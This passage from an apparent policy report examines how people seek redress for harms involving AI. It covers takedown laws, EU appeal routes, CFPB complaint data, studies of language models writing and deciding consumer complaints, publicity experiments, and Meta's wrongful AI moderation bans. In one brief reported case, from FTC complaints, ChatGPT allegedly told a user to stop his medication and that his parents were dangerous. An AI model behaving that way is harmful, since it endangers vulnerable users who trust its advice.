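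Some sites may ignore the Act. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) examined several forums that host such material. To the researchers' knowledge, one honoured neither copyright notices nor requests under the Act, and had no process for removing anything. Another seemed generally to comply. If a site won't remove an image, the victim can still ask Google to remove the link from its search results, which makes the image harder to find but leaves it online.

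Even where the Act is effective, the person pictured has to do most of the work. Li points out in Hindi's article that survivors must still search for the images, document them, file requests, check the results, and start again when the images appear on another site. Generative AI makes this worse because someone can produce a hundred pictures of the same woman in an evening, and none will be an identical copy.

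### Removing too much

The main objection to the Act is that people will use it to take down material that is not an intimate image or that the person pictured agreed to share. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, explains in Techdirt's *Hey Platforms* that a platform risks a fine if it leaves up an image the Act covers, but is protected if it removes the wrong image in good faith. The Act gives users no right to appeal a removal and sets no penalty for filing a false request. She expects wrongful removals to most affect trans people, sex workers who post their own images, and political speech. President Trump told Congress in 2025 that he would use the law himself.

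A rough calculation shows how strong the incentive is. The expected cost of refusing a doubtful request is:

chance that refusing breaks the law × chance that the FTC acts × $53,088

Suppose a platform receives a request that it thinks is probably false, with a 10% chance that refusing it would break the law, and that the FTC pursues one violation in 100. The expected cost of refusing is about $53. A careful review might cost $10, and removing the post unread costs almost nothing, so removing it unread is the cheapest choice. If the FTC instead pursues only one violation in 10,000, the expected cost of refusing falls to about 50 cents, and ignoring the request becomes almost as cheap as granting it. The same law could therefore produce careless removal at one company and neglect at another, depending on how likely each thinks it is to be caught.

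Pfefferkorn told Indicator that she expects platforms close to the administration, X in particular, to face few consequences. In Axios' *What's next for the nation's first AI deepfakes law* (2026), the founder of the Sexual Violence Prevention Association says the FTC may wait for a high-profile case. If so, a celebrity's complaint could influence the rules more than complaints from thousands of schoolgirls.

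Nobody yet knows how much abuse the Act will cause. Many platforms already removed intimate images voluntarily, so some requests under the Act will only replace ones people would have made anyway. Still, X's response to the 25 false copyright claims suggests that a company under legal pressure will grant a well-written request without much checking. Pfefferkorn wants to preserve the law's benefits, and asks platforms to publish how many requests they receive and reject, and how many removals they later reverse. Those numbers would help outsiders look for both wrongful removals and wrongful rejections.

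Platforms could also hide a reported image until someone has reviewed it, as Li's companion paper suggests. The victim would get immediate protection, and a wrongly accused user would lose the post for hours or days instead of permanently. This works only if the platform reviews the image afterwards. Otherwise the image stays hidden, which amounts to removing it.

### How the EU divides attention

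Unlike the Take It Down Act, the DSA covers every kind of illegal content, gives users a right to appeal, and sets no fixed deadline for acting on notices. It also requires platforms to warn people who often send manifestly unfounded notices and, if they continue, to stop processing their notices for a time. Pfefferkorn criticizes the US law for lacking such a safeguard.

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, national regulators can grant trusted flagger status to organisations with expertise in a kind of illegal content, such as child-protection hotlines, and platforms must give their notices priority. These notices can get closer attention as a result. Snapchat, for instance, reported that it reviews every trusted flagger's notice without automated means.

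Few removals begin this way, though. Trujillo and colleagues collected figures for eight social media platforms in the second half of 2025 from the platforms' published reports and the EU database to which the platforms must send a record of each decision. The table gives the number of actions that followed notices, not the number of notices.

| Platform | Ordinary notices, platform's report | Ordinary notices, EU database | Trusted flaggers, platform's report | Trusted flaggers, EU database |
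|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 155,213 | 186,213 | 1,116 | 809 |
| Instagram | 89,275 | 81,599 | 476 | 208 |
| LinkedIn | 484 | 24,570 | none listed | none listed |
| Pinterest | 1,362 | 335 | 362 | none listed |
| Snapchat | 2,961 | 1,755,538 | 407 | 390 |
| TikTok | 95,993 | 59,412 | 120 | 163 |
| X | 388,095 | none listed | 922 | none listed |
| YouTube | 418,761 | 210,933 | 84 | 1 |

The platforms report taking about 3,500 actions in response to trusted flaggers and about 1.15 million in response to ordinary notices, or roughly one for every 330. If trusted flaggers' share of notices received is similar, giving them priority delays everyone else very little. It also directly helps very few people, and only those whose problem falls within the expertise of a flagger with enough staff to take it on.

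The platforms' reports and the database often disagree so badly that neither is safe to rely on. X reported 388,095 actions after ordinary notices and sent no matching records to the database. Snapchat's database records outnumber the actions in its report by almost 600 to one. Without the number of notices each platform received, nobody can work out what share succeeded.

Notices of either kind are a small part of moderation. The same platforms reported nearly 800 million actions on their own initiative, about 690 for every action that followed a notice. Most people who deal with the system are therefore in Declan's position, contesting a decision the company made without being asked. The DSA gives nobody priority in contesting these decisions. A trusted flagger can help to get a photograph removed quickly, but no equivalent organisation can get a wrongly closed account reviewed sooner.

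Declan can use the internal appeal instead, as can someone whose notice the platform has rejected. The share of appeals that succeed, which the Commission puts at 30%, depends on who appeals as well as on how often the platform errs, so the platforms' software may be wrong much less often than that. Suppose a platform makes 100 removals and four are mistakes, which matches the precision that Facebook reported. If all four people appeal, along with nine whose posts did break the rules, and the platform judges every appeal correctly, it will reverse four out of 13 removals, or 31%.

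The last formal step before a court is the out-of-court dispute body, though few complaints get that far. Users can choose any body that a national regulator has certified. Under the DSA, decisions are due within 90 days, or 180 in very complex cases. The platform normally pays the body's fees even when it wins, unless the user has clearly acted in bad faith. Each body must report every year on how many disputes it received, how they ended and how long they took. The DSA does not require it to record who complained, so the reports cannot show whether the bodies mostly serve professional creators, businesses or people like Declan.

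Users choose the dispute body and platforms pay its fees, so a body that often finds for users may attract more cases and earn more. The certification rules require independence, but platforms still have some reason to be suspicious of the rulings. The fees also give platforms a reason to correct obvious mistakes before a dispute begins. Once a body has ruled, however, the platform can refuse to comply, and people who take Meta to the dispute body User Rights rarely get what they asked for. The Commission can fine a large platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for breaking the DSA, but declining to follow one of these rulings is not in itself a breach.

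## Complaining to a consumer regulator

Someone who gets nowhere with a company can complain to a regulator, but most regulators do not take up individual cases. The CFPB, the US regulator for consumer finance, comes closer than most because it forwards complaints to companies, which have to answer. It also publishes how they answered, and researchers have used those records to study who gets a remedy. Congress did not design the CFPB with AI in mind, but no channel for AI harms has a comparable record.

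### How the CFPB handles a complaint

If a bank refuses a man a loan because its scoring software has mixed him up with another customer, he can complain on the website of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). He chooses a type of product, describes the problem in his own words and names the bank. The CFPB forwards the complaint, usually within a day. The bank then has 15 calendar days to reply in writing to him and to the CFPB. If it needs longer, it must send an interim explanation, and it has 60 days in all.

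According to the CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026), the bank also chooses the category for its own answer. It can report that it paid him money, gave him some other relief, such as a corrected record, or only explained its position. It can return the complaint without a full answer if it thinks the complaint is a duplicate, concerns another company or is fraudulent. CFPB staff review whether answers are complete, accurate and on time, but they do not rule on who is right, so the bank decides the complaint itself, much as a platform does when it hears an appeal.

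The table shows how companies answered in 2025, as percentages of the complaints the CFPB sent them, excluding complaints they returned.

| Product | Complaints received | Money paid | Other relief | Explanation only | No timely answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit reports | 5,806,844 | under 1% | 40% | 51% | under 1% |
| Debt collection | 387,424 | under 1% | 23% | 66% | 3% |
| Credit cards | 114,101 | 12% | 19% | 63% | under 1% |
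| Bank accounts | 104,227 | 10% | 5% | 83% | under 1% |
| Mortgages | 30,416 | 2% | 3% | 91% | 1% |
| Student loans | 23,687 | under 1% | 1% | 66% | 31% |
| All products | 6,635,408 | under 1% | 37% | 53% | under 1% |

Companies answered 99.6% of complaints on time, but most people received only an explanation. Companies reported paying $104.8 million in total, which the CFPB has not verified. They paid an average of about $573 per complaint received about bank accounts and 36 cents per complaint about credit reports. The difference is partly justified, because someone with a mistake in their credit report mainly needs a correction.

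Companies also returned about 469,800 complaints because they suspected fraud, and one national credit bureau accounted for more than 90% of these. The CFPB leaves such complaints out of its public database. Many may be fraudulent, but a company that applies this label to a genuine complaint avoids answering it and keeps it off the public record.

### More complaints and less published

The CFPB received 352,400 complaints in 2019 and 6.6 million in 2025, when 88% were about credit reports. According to PYMNTS's *CFPB Revises Complaint Portal After Credit Reporting Surge* (2026), the CFPB blames the increase on groups including credit repair firms, which charge people to get bad entries removed from their credit reports, and social media influencers who tell followers to complain. The CFPB also mentions "AI tools" that can act on a person's behalf. The American Financial Services Association,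 a lenders' trade group, had objected that the portal has little quality control and that its members spend money answering baseless complaints, according to JD Supra's *Consumer Financial Services Bites of the Month* (2026).

In June 2026 the CFPB changed its complaint process, citing abuse of the portal (Berry, 2026, *CFPB makes changes to complaint portal, citing abuse*). It set a standard procedure for credit bureaus, strengthened identity protections and said it would focus on complaints that deserve a substantive answer. People who complain about a credit bureau now see two new notices and must make a formal declaration, according to Cooley's *CFPB Adds Disclosures to Consumer Complaint Portal*.

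In 2025 the companies reported giving some non-monetary relief in 40% of complaints about credit reports, which makes it hard to believe that nearly all of the new complaints are baseless. A credit bureau may sometimes delete a disputed entry because that costs less than checking it, so the share of justified complaints could be lower, but nobody outside the companies can tell by how much.

On 14 August 2026 the CFPB also stopped publishing its charts of complaint data and the complaint narratives, which people had written in their own words and agreed to make public. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB ends publication of consumer complaint narratives and data visualizations* (2026) notes that the database itself continues because the Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 law on financial regulation, requires it. The CFPB argued that the narratives were unverified, gave one side of a dispute and had little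 public use.

Critics replied that the public has lost a way to hold companies to account. Jacobs (2026), in *The Federal Agency That's Supposed to Protect Consumers*, describes repeatedly using the narratives for investigations at ProPublica. The National Consumer Law Center's *Trump Administration Removes Consumer Reports from Public Database* makes a similar objection and puts the number of complaints to date at more than 17 million. Pluta (2026), a former head of the CFPB's complaints office, also objects in *I Led the Team That Built the CFPB's Complaint Database*.

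The CFPB is right that narratives are a poor sample, partly because only some complainants agreed to publication. But a reporter looking for a new kind of problem does not need a representative sample. Five people describing the same strange refusal may be enough to start asking questions. The narratives matter for AI because the CFPB sorts complaints by financial product. A complaint from a customer stuck in a loop with a bank's chatbot would appear under "bank accounts", and only the narrative would mention the chatbot. The CFPB was tracking complaints about such chatbots by 2023, according to Inman's *Regulators are tracking complaints about deficient financial chatbots* (2023). Outsiders can no longer read the narratives, though CFPB staff can.

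### Regulators that only collect complaints

The FTC takes complaints about almost any business, including AI companies. It stores them in a database that law enforcement agencies can search and uses them to choose targets for investigation, but it does not forward them to the company or ask the company to respond.

In October 2025 the magazine WIRED reported on 200 complaints mentioning ChatGPT that it had obtained from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Many were routine, such as those from people who could not cancel a subscription. At least seven alleged that the chatbot had caused delusions, paranoia or a spiritual crisis. One woman in Utah complained that ChatGPT was advising her son not to take his prescribed medication and telling him that his parents were dangerous. Several people said they had gone to the FTC because they could not reach anyone at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

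Seven complaints cannot show how common the problem is. In the same month, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of its weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in their conversations. With about 800 million weekly users, that is roughly 560,000 people. Many may have been ill already, and the chatbot may have made no difference to most. But if it harmed even one in 1,000, that would be 560 people, 80 times the number who complained.

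The FTC opened an inquiry into companion chatbots in September 2025, ordering seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, to explain how they protect children. Families had already filed widely reported lawsuits over the deaths of teenagers, so the complaints may have had little to do with the decision. An inquiry like this could lead to safer products, but the woman in Utah would not get a reply from it.

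Under Article 85 of the EU's AI Act, anyone with grounds to believe that someone has broken the Act can complain to the relevant market surveillance authority, the national regulator that checks whether products follow EU rules. The authority must take the complaint into account and handle it under its own procedures, but Article 85 sets no deadline and does not entitle the complainant to a decision or a remedy. EU data protection law gives complainants stronger rights, because a data protection authority must tell them about the progress and outcome of their case, and they can go to court if they hear nothing for three months.

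People have been able to complain under Article 85 since 2 August 2026, but there is not much yet that they can complain about. The ban on certain practices, such as some kinds of social scoring, is in force, and so is the duty to make clear that a chatbot is a machine. A job applicant rejected by a screening program can also complain to the authority, but most of the employer's relevant duties do not begin until December 2027. The Act does not list content moderation among its high-risk uses, so the platform that closed Declan's account may not have broken it.

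A complainant also needs an authority to write to. EU countries had to name these authorities by August 2025, but many missed the deadline. Ireland has divided the work among more than a dozen existing regulators, so a complainant there would first have to work out which one is responsible.

### Who gets money back

Two papers by the economists Haendler and Heimer address this question and appear to disagree. The first, *The Financial Restitution Gap in Consumer Finance* (2021), studied complaints to the CFPB from January 2014 to March 2020. Companies paid money in about 5% of them, and the chance of payment was about 30% lower in poorer and more heavily African American areas. The rate was 6.26% for complaints from the richest fifth of areas and 4.21% for those from the poorest fifth. It was 5.92% where African Americans made up the smallest share of residents and 3.95% where they made up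 the largest.

The public database does not record a complainant's income or race, so the researchers used census figures for the complainant's county. This treats rich and poor neighbourhoods in the same county as alike, which probably makes the measured gap smaller than the real one. The researchers also could not tell which complaints deserved payment. If people in poorer areas complained more often about things for which no company would owe them money, some of the gap would not be due to unequal treatment.

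Haendler and Heimer looked for such differences and found little. The gap appeared across most financial products, and complaints from poorer areas were about as readable as the rest and mentioned refunds about as often. There was hardly any gap under President Obama, and it grew after Donald Trump won the 2016 election, before the CFPB's leadership changed. The researchers concluded from this timing that companies expected a more lenient regulator and became less generous, above all to customers who brought them less business. They had no direct evidence that the amount of business a customer brought made a difference.

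*The Hidden Costs of Financial Services* (Haendler and Heimer, 2025) uses confidential data from the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) on nearly two million complaints filed since 2014. Successful complainants received $1,470 on average. People with higher incomes and more education were more likely to ask explicitly for a refund, allege fraud and attach documents, and companies were more responsive to them as a result. When the CFPB screened a company's answers and sent it a confidential report on the weaknesses it found, the company paid out more, but better-off complainants gained disproportionately.

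Both papers find that better-off people get money more often, but they give different reasons, partly because they measured different things. A readable complaint can still fail to ask for anything or to include a bank statement, so equally readable complaints may not be equally strong. But the 2021 paper also searched for words about refunds and found no difference, while the 2025 paper found that better-off people request refunds more. The 2025 paper has better evidence on this point, because only 39% of complaints in the earlier data had a public narrative and the researchers could not see attached documents.

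The papers also seem to disagree about whether a stronger regulator helps poorer people. The 2021 paper compared two presidencies, but many other things changed between them, including a rise in complaints about credit reports, which rarely lead to payment. The 2025 evidence on reviews is more specific, so it deserves more weight. Both findings could still be right. A company that fears the regulator in general may pay on doubtful complaints to avoid trouble, which would help people who argue their case badly. A company that has just received a report on its incomplete answers may recheck its files and pay where they contain a request and a receipt. Neither paper tests this explanation.

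To help poorer complainants, a regulator would therefore have to do more than press companies to answer properly. In *The Hidden Costs of Financial Services* (2025), a podcast from the law firm Ballard Spahr, the two economists suggest flagging complaints that are badly written but possibly valid, so that someone reviews them again and asks for documents.

The company matters too, although the 2025 paper found little evidence that differences between firms drive the results. *From Complaint Narratives to Monetary Relief* (Wang, Zhu and Chen, 2026) examined 176,942 complaints about bank accounts, of which 14.9% led to payment. The bank's name predicted payment better than the issue, the state or the type of account. Bank of America typically paid in 30% to 50% of cases, while Capital One usually paid in fewer than 15%, and in fewer than 5% in later years. These comparisons do not adjust for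 differences between the banks' customers or their complaints, which may explain part of the conflict with the 2025 paper. But customers alone seem unlikely to account for a difference this large.

The gap in payments comes on top of Raval's finding that entirely Black areas file 61% fewer complaints per victim than areas with no Black residents. If complaints from the Black areas were also a third less likely to succeed, a victim there would be about a quarter as likely to get money as a victim in an area with no Black residents (0.39 × 0.67 = 0.26). This is only an illustration, because the two figures come from different kinds of complaint and different ways of grouping areas, but it shows how a channel could be moderately unfair to the complaints it receives and still serve one group very badly.

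### Missed deadlines for older people and service members

A company can also treat people unequally by answering some of them late. Yidan Sun, Daiqi He and Mayank Kejriwal analysed 1,273,653 complaints to the CFPB from 2014 to 2022. The database records only whether a company met its deadline, so they could not measure how many days anyone waited or how good the answer was. Complainants could identify themselves as aged 62 or over, or as service members (including veterans). About 90% did neither.

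The Washington Times (2026) gives estimates adjusted for product, state, year and neighbourhood poverty. For the general public, the chance of a timely answer rose from 97.7% in 2014 to 99.4% in 2022. For service members it rose from 96.9% to 99.1%, and the gap between the two groups was widest in 2016, at 1.8 percentage points. Older people began slightly ahead of the general public, at 98.2%, but reached only 98.8% by 2022.

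These gaps are small. The 2022 figures imply about 65 extra late answers among 10,788 complaints from older people, and about 80 among 26,533 from service members. But companies were twice as likely to miss the deadline for an older person as for someone in the general public (1.2% against 0.6%). People in poorer neighbourhoods also received late answers more often, and the gap was widest for older people in those neighbourhoods.

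The researchers do not claim that companies discriminated. Older people complain more about fraud, foreclosure and medical debt, which take longer to sort out. Gruet's *Older Americans and Veterans Wait Longer for Financial Justice* quotes Kejriwal as saying that a service to help older people and veterans write better complaints would probably remove the differences.

### Writing a complaint with a language model

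Language models such as ChatGPT offer this kind of help to anyone who can use them. *The adoption and efficacy of large language models* (Shin, Kim and Shin, 2026) analysed 1,134,512 complaints to the CFPB from 2015 to 2024. It counted a complaint as AI-written only if AI-detection software gave its narrative a score of at least 99%. The share of AI-written complaints rose from near zero before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 to 9.8% by March 2024. Companies granted relief, either money or a correction, in 49.3% of the AI-written complaints and 39.9% of those probably written by people.

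That 9.4-point difference does not show that ChatGPT helped, because people who use it may have different problems, more education or more persistence. The ideal test would decide at random who uses ChatGPT. When that isn't possible, economists look for an instrumental variable, which is something that affects whether people use ChatGPT but has no other influence on whether they get relief. Shin and colleagues used the share of households with internet access and the share of residents who speak a language other than English at home in the complainant's postal area, both measured before ChatGPT's release. In areas where either share was higher, more complaints were AI-written.

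In its simplest form, the calculation is:

effect of AI writing = difference in relief between areas ÷ difference in AI use between areas

Suppose two areas are alike except that 12% of complaints are AI-written in one and 2% in the other. Companies grant relief in 40.7% of complaints from the first area and 40.0% from the second. AI writing must then raise the chance of relief by seven points for those who use it (0.7 ÷ 10 = 7%). The real analysis used a regression that also controlled for income, education, date, state, product and the content of the complaint, and estimated an effect of 6.9 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.9 to 8.9.

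These results depend on the assumption that the two features of an area affect relief only through AI use. A test on 624,588 complaints from before ChatGPT, when AI writing could not have been the cause, found no sign that either feature predicted relief. But something else may have changed in those areas after ChatGPT appeared. For example, credit repair firms may have begun sending mass-produced complaints from neighbourhoods with many immigrants. The method magnifies such errors. In the example above, if another cause produced 0.3 of the 0.7 points, the true effect would be four points, not seven.

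The analysis also suggests that people with worse prospects were more likely to use ChatGPT. Allowing for the date and type of complaint roughly halved the apparent benefit of AI writing, and correcting for who chose to use it restored most of that benefit, as one would expect if users would otherwise have done worse than average. Early use was highest in areas where many residents speak another language at home, and by 2024 it had spread fairly evenly. The analysis calls the technology an "equalizer", but the data cannot show whether it prompted complaints from people who would otherwise have kept quiet.

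Three experiments tested whether better writing alone makes a company more likely to compensate a complainant. In them, 1,010 people played the part of a company's complaint handler and rated how likely they would be to offer compensation, from one to seven. ChatGPT had edited some of the complaints for clarity, coherence or professionalism. Editing raised the average rating by about 0.3 points in the first two experiments and by 0.17 in the third, which kept the original and edited versions the same length. This effect was substantial, since real complaints that had won money scored only about half a point higher in an earlier pilot than those that had not. The participants had no company money at stake, though many had worked in finance.

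The data end in March 2024, when the CFPB received far fewer complaints than it does now. If companies have since begun to associate polished writing with credit repair firms, such writing may now help complainants less or even hurt them. The CFPB has stopped publishing narratives, so outside researchers can no longer check this using its public data.

### When a language model decides the complaint

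Companies can also use language models to answer complaints. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026) tested how much the way a person writes affects such a model's response. The main test used 1,000 complaints from the CFPB's database. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini, were each told to rewrite every complaint in 36 styles while keeping all the facts. The styles combined two ages, three kinds of place, two levels of education and three levels of social status. The same two models and a third system, Jev, then decided whether the bank should do nothing, correct something or pay. Jev gives a probability for each option.

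On average, complaints written in the style of older, college-educated or higher-status people did slightly better, but the chance of payment differed by no more than 0.5 percentage points between any two groups. Place had no detectable effect.

The results for individual complaints were less reassuring. When Priest compared two styles of the same complaint, the systems made different decisions about money in 2.6% to 6.3% of pairs. These figures look low partly because the systems seldom awarded money. GPT-4o-mini awarded it to 8.6% of the versions and made different decisions in 3.8% of pairs. In half of those pairs, or 1.9% of all pairs, only the first version won money. So a complaint that wins money in one style has about a 22% chance of losing it in another (1.9 ÷ 8.6). For GPT-5-mini, the chance is about 28%.

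Gaps between groups can be small despite these disagreements because the individual differences mostly cancel out. Suppose 100 people each write a complaint in both a college style and a high-school style. Three of them win money only with the college version, and two only with the high-school version. The college style wins just one more complaint in 100, but the choice of style decides the result for five people.

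Social style explained very little of this instability, about 1.6% of the variation between versions of a complaint in Jev's case. Most of the rest came from which model did the rewriting and from incidental differences in wording. The same text changed category 2.5% of the time when it was scored twice.

The rewriting may have changed the facts in some versions, but this does not seem to explain most of GPT-4o-mini's disagreements. Two other models checked a sample and flagged an important change in 3.3% and 11.7% of versions, and leaving out the flagged versions only reduced the disagreements from 5.0% of pairs to 4.7%. Deliberately changing the facts, by adding a documented bank error or making the problem the customer's own fault, changed the systems' decisions at least 49 times as much as the largest difference in style.

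Priest then had GPT-4o-mini rewrite every complaint in one plain, polite style before the decision. This cut the education gap in GPT-4o-mini's own decisions by 94% and the status gap by 87%, while the model kept nearly all of its sensitivity to facts. With Jev, rewriting reversed the age and education gaps, so that younger and less educated styles did slightly better. Rewriting did not make individual decisions clearly steadier in either system, because the rewritten complaint is still only one possible wording and decisions depend on the wording. When GPT-4o-mini instead decided by majority vote over three standard styles, disagreements fell only from 4.1% to 3.6% of pairs.

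A language model produced the writing styles, so they may not match how the groups write, and the study did not vary race, gender, dialect or English as a second language. The two OpenAI models are small and well behind the best models of November 2026, although a company with millions of complaints might well choose a cheap one. The study had no correct answer for each complaint, so it shows that the decisions were inconsistent but not which ones were mistaken.

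### Why the two results do not conflict

Shin's team found that writing with AI raises the chance of relief by 6.9 percentage points, while Priest found that style barely changes the average result. The studies compared different texts. Shin's team compared complaints that people probably wrote themselves with ones that a language model wrote or improved. In Priest's main test, a language model wrote every version, including those in a less educated style, so even the weakest were probably clear and complete. That test did not include confused originals, such as a complaint with the important date in the last line.

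Who or what made the decisions also differed. The companies in Shin's data probably relied mostly on staff, who may lose patience with a rambling complaint or take a professional tone as a sign that the customer will not give up. A language model reads a rambling complaint as fast as a tidy one. The studies also measured different outcomes, since Shin's team counted corrections as relief and Priest's 0.5-point figure covers only money.

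Together, the studies suggest that using a model to decide complaints could reduce the advantage of writing well and make outcomes depend partly on luck. Complainants couldn't reduce the role of luck, because no writing style reliably wins, but the company could, for instance by running each complaint through the model several times and sending those with mixed results to a person.

### How far bank complaints can stand in for AI harms

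Some of these complaints already concern AI, such as the one from the man whose bank's software confused him with someone else. For other reports of AI harm, the evidence applies best to channels where people argue their case in writing and the company decides, such as Declan's appeal. He would probably do better if he asked plainly for his account back, attached the photograph and wrote clearly, and people who do not know to do this would probably do worse. A takedown form with a menu of categories leaves less room for good writing, so the choice of category may matter more.

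Evidence is harder to get in many AI cases. A bank customer can attach a statement showing the disputed fee, but a rejected job applicant has no copy of the score that hiring software gave her, and only the company knows how the software produced it. The advantage that better-off people gain from attaching documents might disappear if nobody has any, or it might grow if only people with lawyers can force the company to hand over its records.

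Banks answer 99.6% of complaints on time because a regulator sends them the complaints and records which banks are late. Outside finance, no US regulator does this for complaints about AI systems, so the high response rate does not carry over. Bank complaints also usually involve money that the company can refund, whereas a victim of a fake nude needs the image removed, and a rejected applicant needs someone to reconsider her application.

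The one-third gap in payments is therefore a better guide to who is likely to lose out than to how much they will lose. Measuring the gap for AI harms would require either the companies' records of complaints and outcomes, broken down by who complained, or a matched audit of their complaint channels.

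## Taking the complaint to the press or social media

Someone who gets nowhere with a company or regulator can still complain in public, by posting on social media or writing to a journalist. People who do this often get results, but they differ in other ways from people who wait for a reply, so their results may not be due to publicity alone. The best experiment so far to isolate the effect of publicity concerns factory pollution in China.

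### An experiment with polluting factories

The Chinese government requires 24,620 large industrial polluters to run monitors that record their emissions every hour, and it publishes the readings. Local regulators can therefore see which firms break the limits, but more than a third of the firms broke them in 2019. Buntaine, Greenstone and colleagues (2024) tested whether complaining to regulators about violations they can already see still changes what happens (*Does the Squeaky Wheel Get More Grease?*).

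The researchers divided the firms at random. When a firm in the largest group, five sevenths of the total, broke a limit, a volunteer complained privately by sending the local regulator a direct message, using the government's complaint website or hotline, or telephoning the firm. For another seventh of the firms, the volunteer posted the complaint on Weibo, a Chinese social network similar to Twitter, and tagged the regulator. Nobody from the experiment complained about the remaining seventh. The public and private complaints had essentially the same content, and the volunteers revealed nothing about their background. They filed 2,941 complaints between May and December 2020.

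On an average day, 0.94% of the firms in the group without complaints broke a pollution limit. Private complaints reduced that rate by 24% and public ones by 62%, to roughly 0.36%. The 2035 Initiative's *Public participation in governance strengthens pollution enforcement*, a summary of the published article, rounds the two effects to 25% and more than 60%. Public complaints also lowered the sulphur dioxide concentration in firms' emissions by 12.2%, while private complaints had no clear effect on it.

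The team also hired a promotion company to make half of the Weibo posts look more popular by adding about ten likes and shares to each, when posts otherwise averaged fewer than one. Regulators replied to about 15.5% of the ordinary posts, and the reply rate for promoted posts was about six percentage points higher, a relative increase of 40%. When a post was promoted, their written replies were also twice as long on average, and they were nearly 65% more likely to inspect the factory.

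In interviews before the experiment, regulators said that politicians press them to protect local firms, but that a protest over pollution could end their careers. A public complaint signals that other people may be angry too. But regulators responded no more than usual when volunteers threatened in a private message to go to a higher level of government. A threat to contact local newspapers made no clear difference either, though that estimate is less precise.

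### Whether the quiet firms got worse

Publicity might only shift regulators' attention from some polluters to others. If inspectors spend their week on factories that people have complained about on Weibo, other factories could pollute more. Buntaine's team designed the experiment to check for this. They assigned 95% of firms to receive complaints in 60% of cities, and 70% of firms in the other 40%. If regulators were only moving inspectors between firms, the firms without complaints should have done worse in the cities where more firms received them.

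Violations among the firms left alone were about the same in cities with more complaints as in cities with fewer. Sulphur dioxide in the outdoor air was 3.5% lower in the cities with more complaints, but that result is only weakly significant. Just one firm in 20 was left alone in those cities, so the experiment could have missed a small deterioration. It also had no city without complaints for comparison.

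How far this applies to AI depends on why the quiet firms were not neglected. The researchers concluded that regulators had enough capacity to enforce the limits but lacked the pressure. Most of the large polluters already had the equipment they needed, and some switched it off to save energy. An inspector could solve that by making them switch it back on. In contrast, a moderator who spends half an hour on Declan's photograph because a newspaper asked about it has half an hour less for everyone else, unless the platform hires more staff. The facts were also clearer in China. A monitor had recorded each violation, whereas Declan's platform disputes that he is innocent.

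The experiment is therefore strong evidence that publicity itself gets a response, even when the complainant has no special status and no new facts. It is weaker evidence that people who stay quiet lose nothing, at least where staff time is the main constraint. Unlike Chinese officials, companies are also more likely to worry about customers, advertisers and regulators than about street protests.

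### Whom companies answer in public

People who complain on social media do so under their own profiles, where staff can see how many followers they have and often what they look like. The best evidence on how this affects the response comes from airlines. *When Social Media Delivers Customer Service* (Gunarathne, Rui and Seidmann, 2018) analysed more than three million tweets sent to seven major US airlines between September 2014 and May 2015. The airlines answered fewer than half of the complaints. Customers with more followers were more likely to get a reply, and got it faster.

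The paper opens with the film director Kevin Smith, who had 1.6 million Twitter followers when Southwest Airlines told him to leave a plane in 2010. He tweeted a complaint, and the airline responded in 16 minutes. Ordinary customers can get results too. In 2014 Lauren Munhoven, who lived on an island in Alaska, spent an hour on the phone with General Motors about a recall, and the staff kept telling her to drive to a dealer. After she tweeted, the company agreed to pay for a $600 ferry trip and a rental car.

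Airlines were also less likely to answer a tweet that mentioned several accounts. Gunarathne and her co-authors compare this to the bystander effect, in which people are less likely to help when others are present. Someone who tags the company, a regulator and three newspapers in one post may therefore make the company less likely to reply. These are correlations, and people with many followers may also write clearer complaints or complain about more serious problems.

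In *Whose and What Social Media Complaints Have Happier Resolutions?* (2017), the same researchers surveyed 1,500 customers who had recently complained to one airline on Twitter. The more influential customers were more satisfied with the outcome. This could mean the airline treated them better, but the researchers acknowledge that popular people may be happier in general.

*Racial Bias in Customer Service*, a later paper by the same team, examined whether airlines' responses also varied by race. It covered more than 57,000 complaints and used facial recognition to infer each customer's race from their profile picture. Airlines responded to 49.5% of complaints from white customers, 50.07% from Asian customers and 44.78% from Black customers (Rui, 2024). The raw rate for Black customers was about 10% lower than for white customers. Compared with similar white customers, Black customers were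 12% less likely to get a reply, according to the University of Pittsburgh.

The gap disappeared when no picture revealed the customer's race, which suggests that staff were reacting to the picture rather than the complaint. The researchers recommend hiding profile pictures from staff. An airline can do this in its own software, but anyone who opens the customer's profile can still see the picture.

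These studies measured replies, which may be no more than an apology with a link to a form. They also predate the current use of AI in customer service. But a public complaint about an AI system still shows the user's face and follower count, which a well-designed appeal form can hide from the person who decides.

### The wrongful bans at Meta

The longest public record of people trying to escalate complaints about harm from AI is about Meta. In 2025, tens of thousands of people around the world complained that the company had closed their Facebook or Instagram accounts by mistake. Many said Meta had wrongly accused them of breaking its rules on child sexual exploitation. They blamed its AI moderation and believed software was also deciding their appeals.

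More than 500 of them wrote to the BBC, whose article *Angry, confused and worried about police* (2025) tells four of their stories. Lucia, a 21-year-old in Texas who wants to work in juvenile justice, lost her account for just over two weeks. Meta never told her which post had caused this, but she suspected a picture of herself and a friend of the same age in bikini tops. The company restored her account about seven hours after the BBC raised her case with its press office, but didn't explain why.

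Yassmine Boussihmed had spent five years building an Instagram profile for her dress shop in the Netherlands. Meta closed it in April and restored it in August, the same week the BBC sent questions. Five minutes after restoring it, Meta suspended her personal account again, though the shop's account stayed open. Duncan Edmonstone, who has advanced lung cancer, lost contact with his Facebook support groups for 12 days over an alleged breach of cybersecurity rules.

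Neither human review nor a journalist's help protected Ryan, a former teacher in London, from Meta's bans. Meta banned him in May, accusing him of child exploitation, and he spent a month appealing. The BBC understood that a human moderator checked the case in June and upheld the ban. At the end of July, Meta restored the account and apologised. Then the BBC asked Meta about his case, and within hours the company banned him again on Instagram and, for the first time, on Facebook. Facebook let him back two days later, but Instagram did not. The BBC's enquiry may have prompted a new check that went wrong, or the timing may have been coincidental.

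Meta had admitted in June 2025 that it was closing some Facebook Groups by mistake, but it denied a wider problem with accounts and did not comment to the BBC on these cases. The OECD's news-based incident monitor nevertheless lists the bans as *Meta's AI Moderation Wrongly Bans Thousands of Instagram and Facebook Users* (2025).

### Another year of bans

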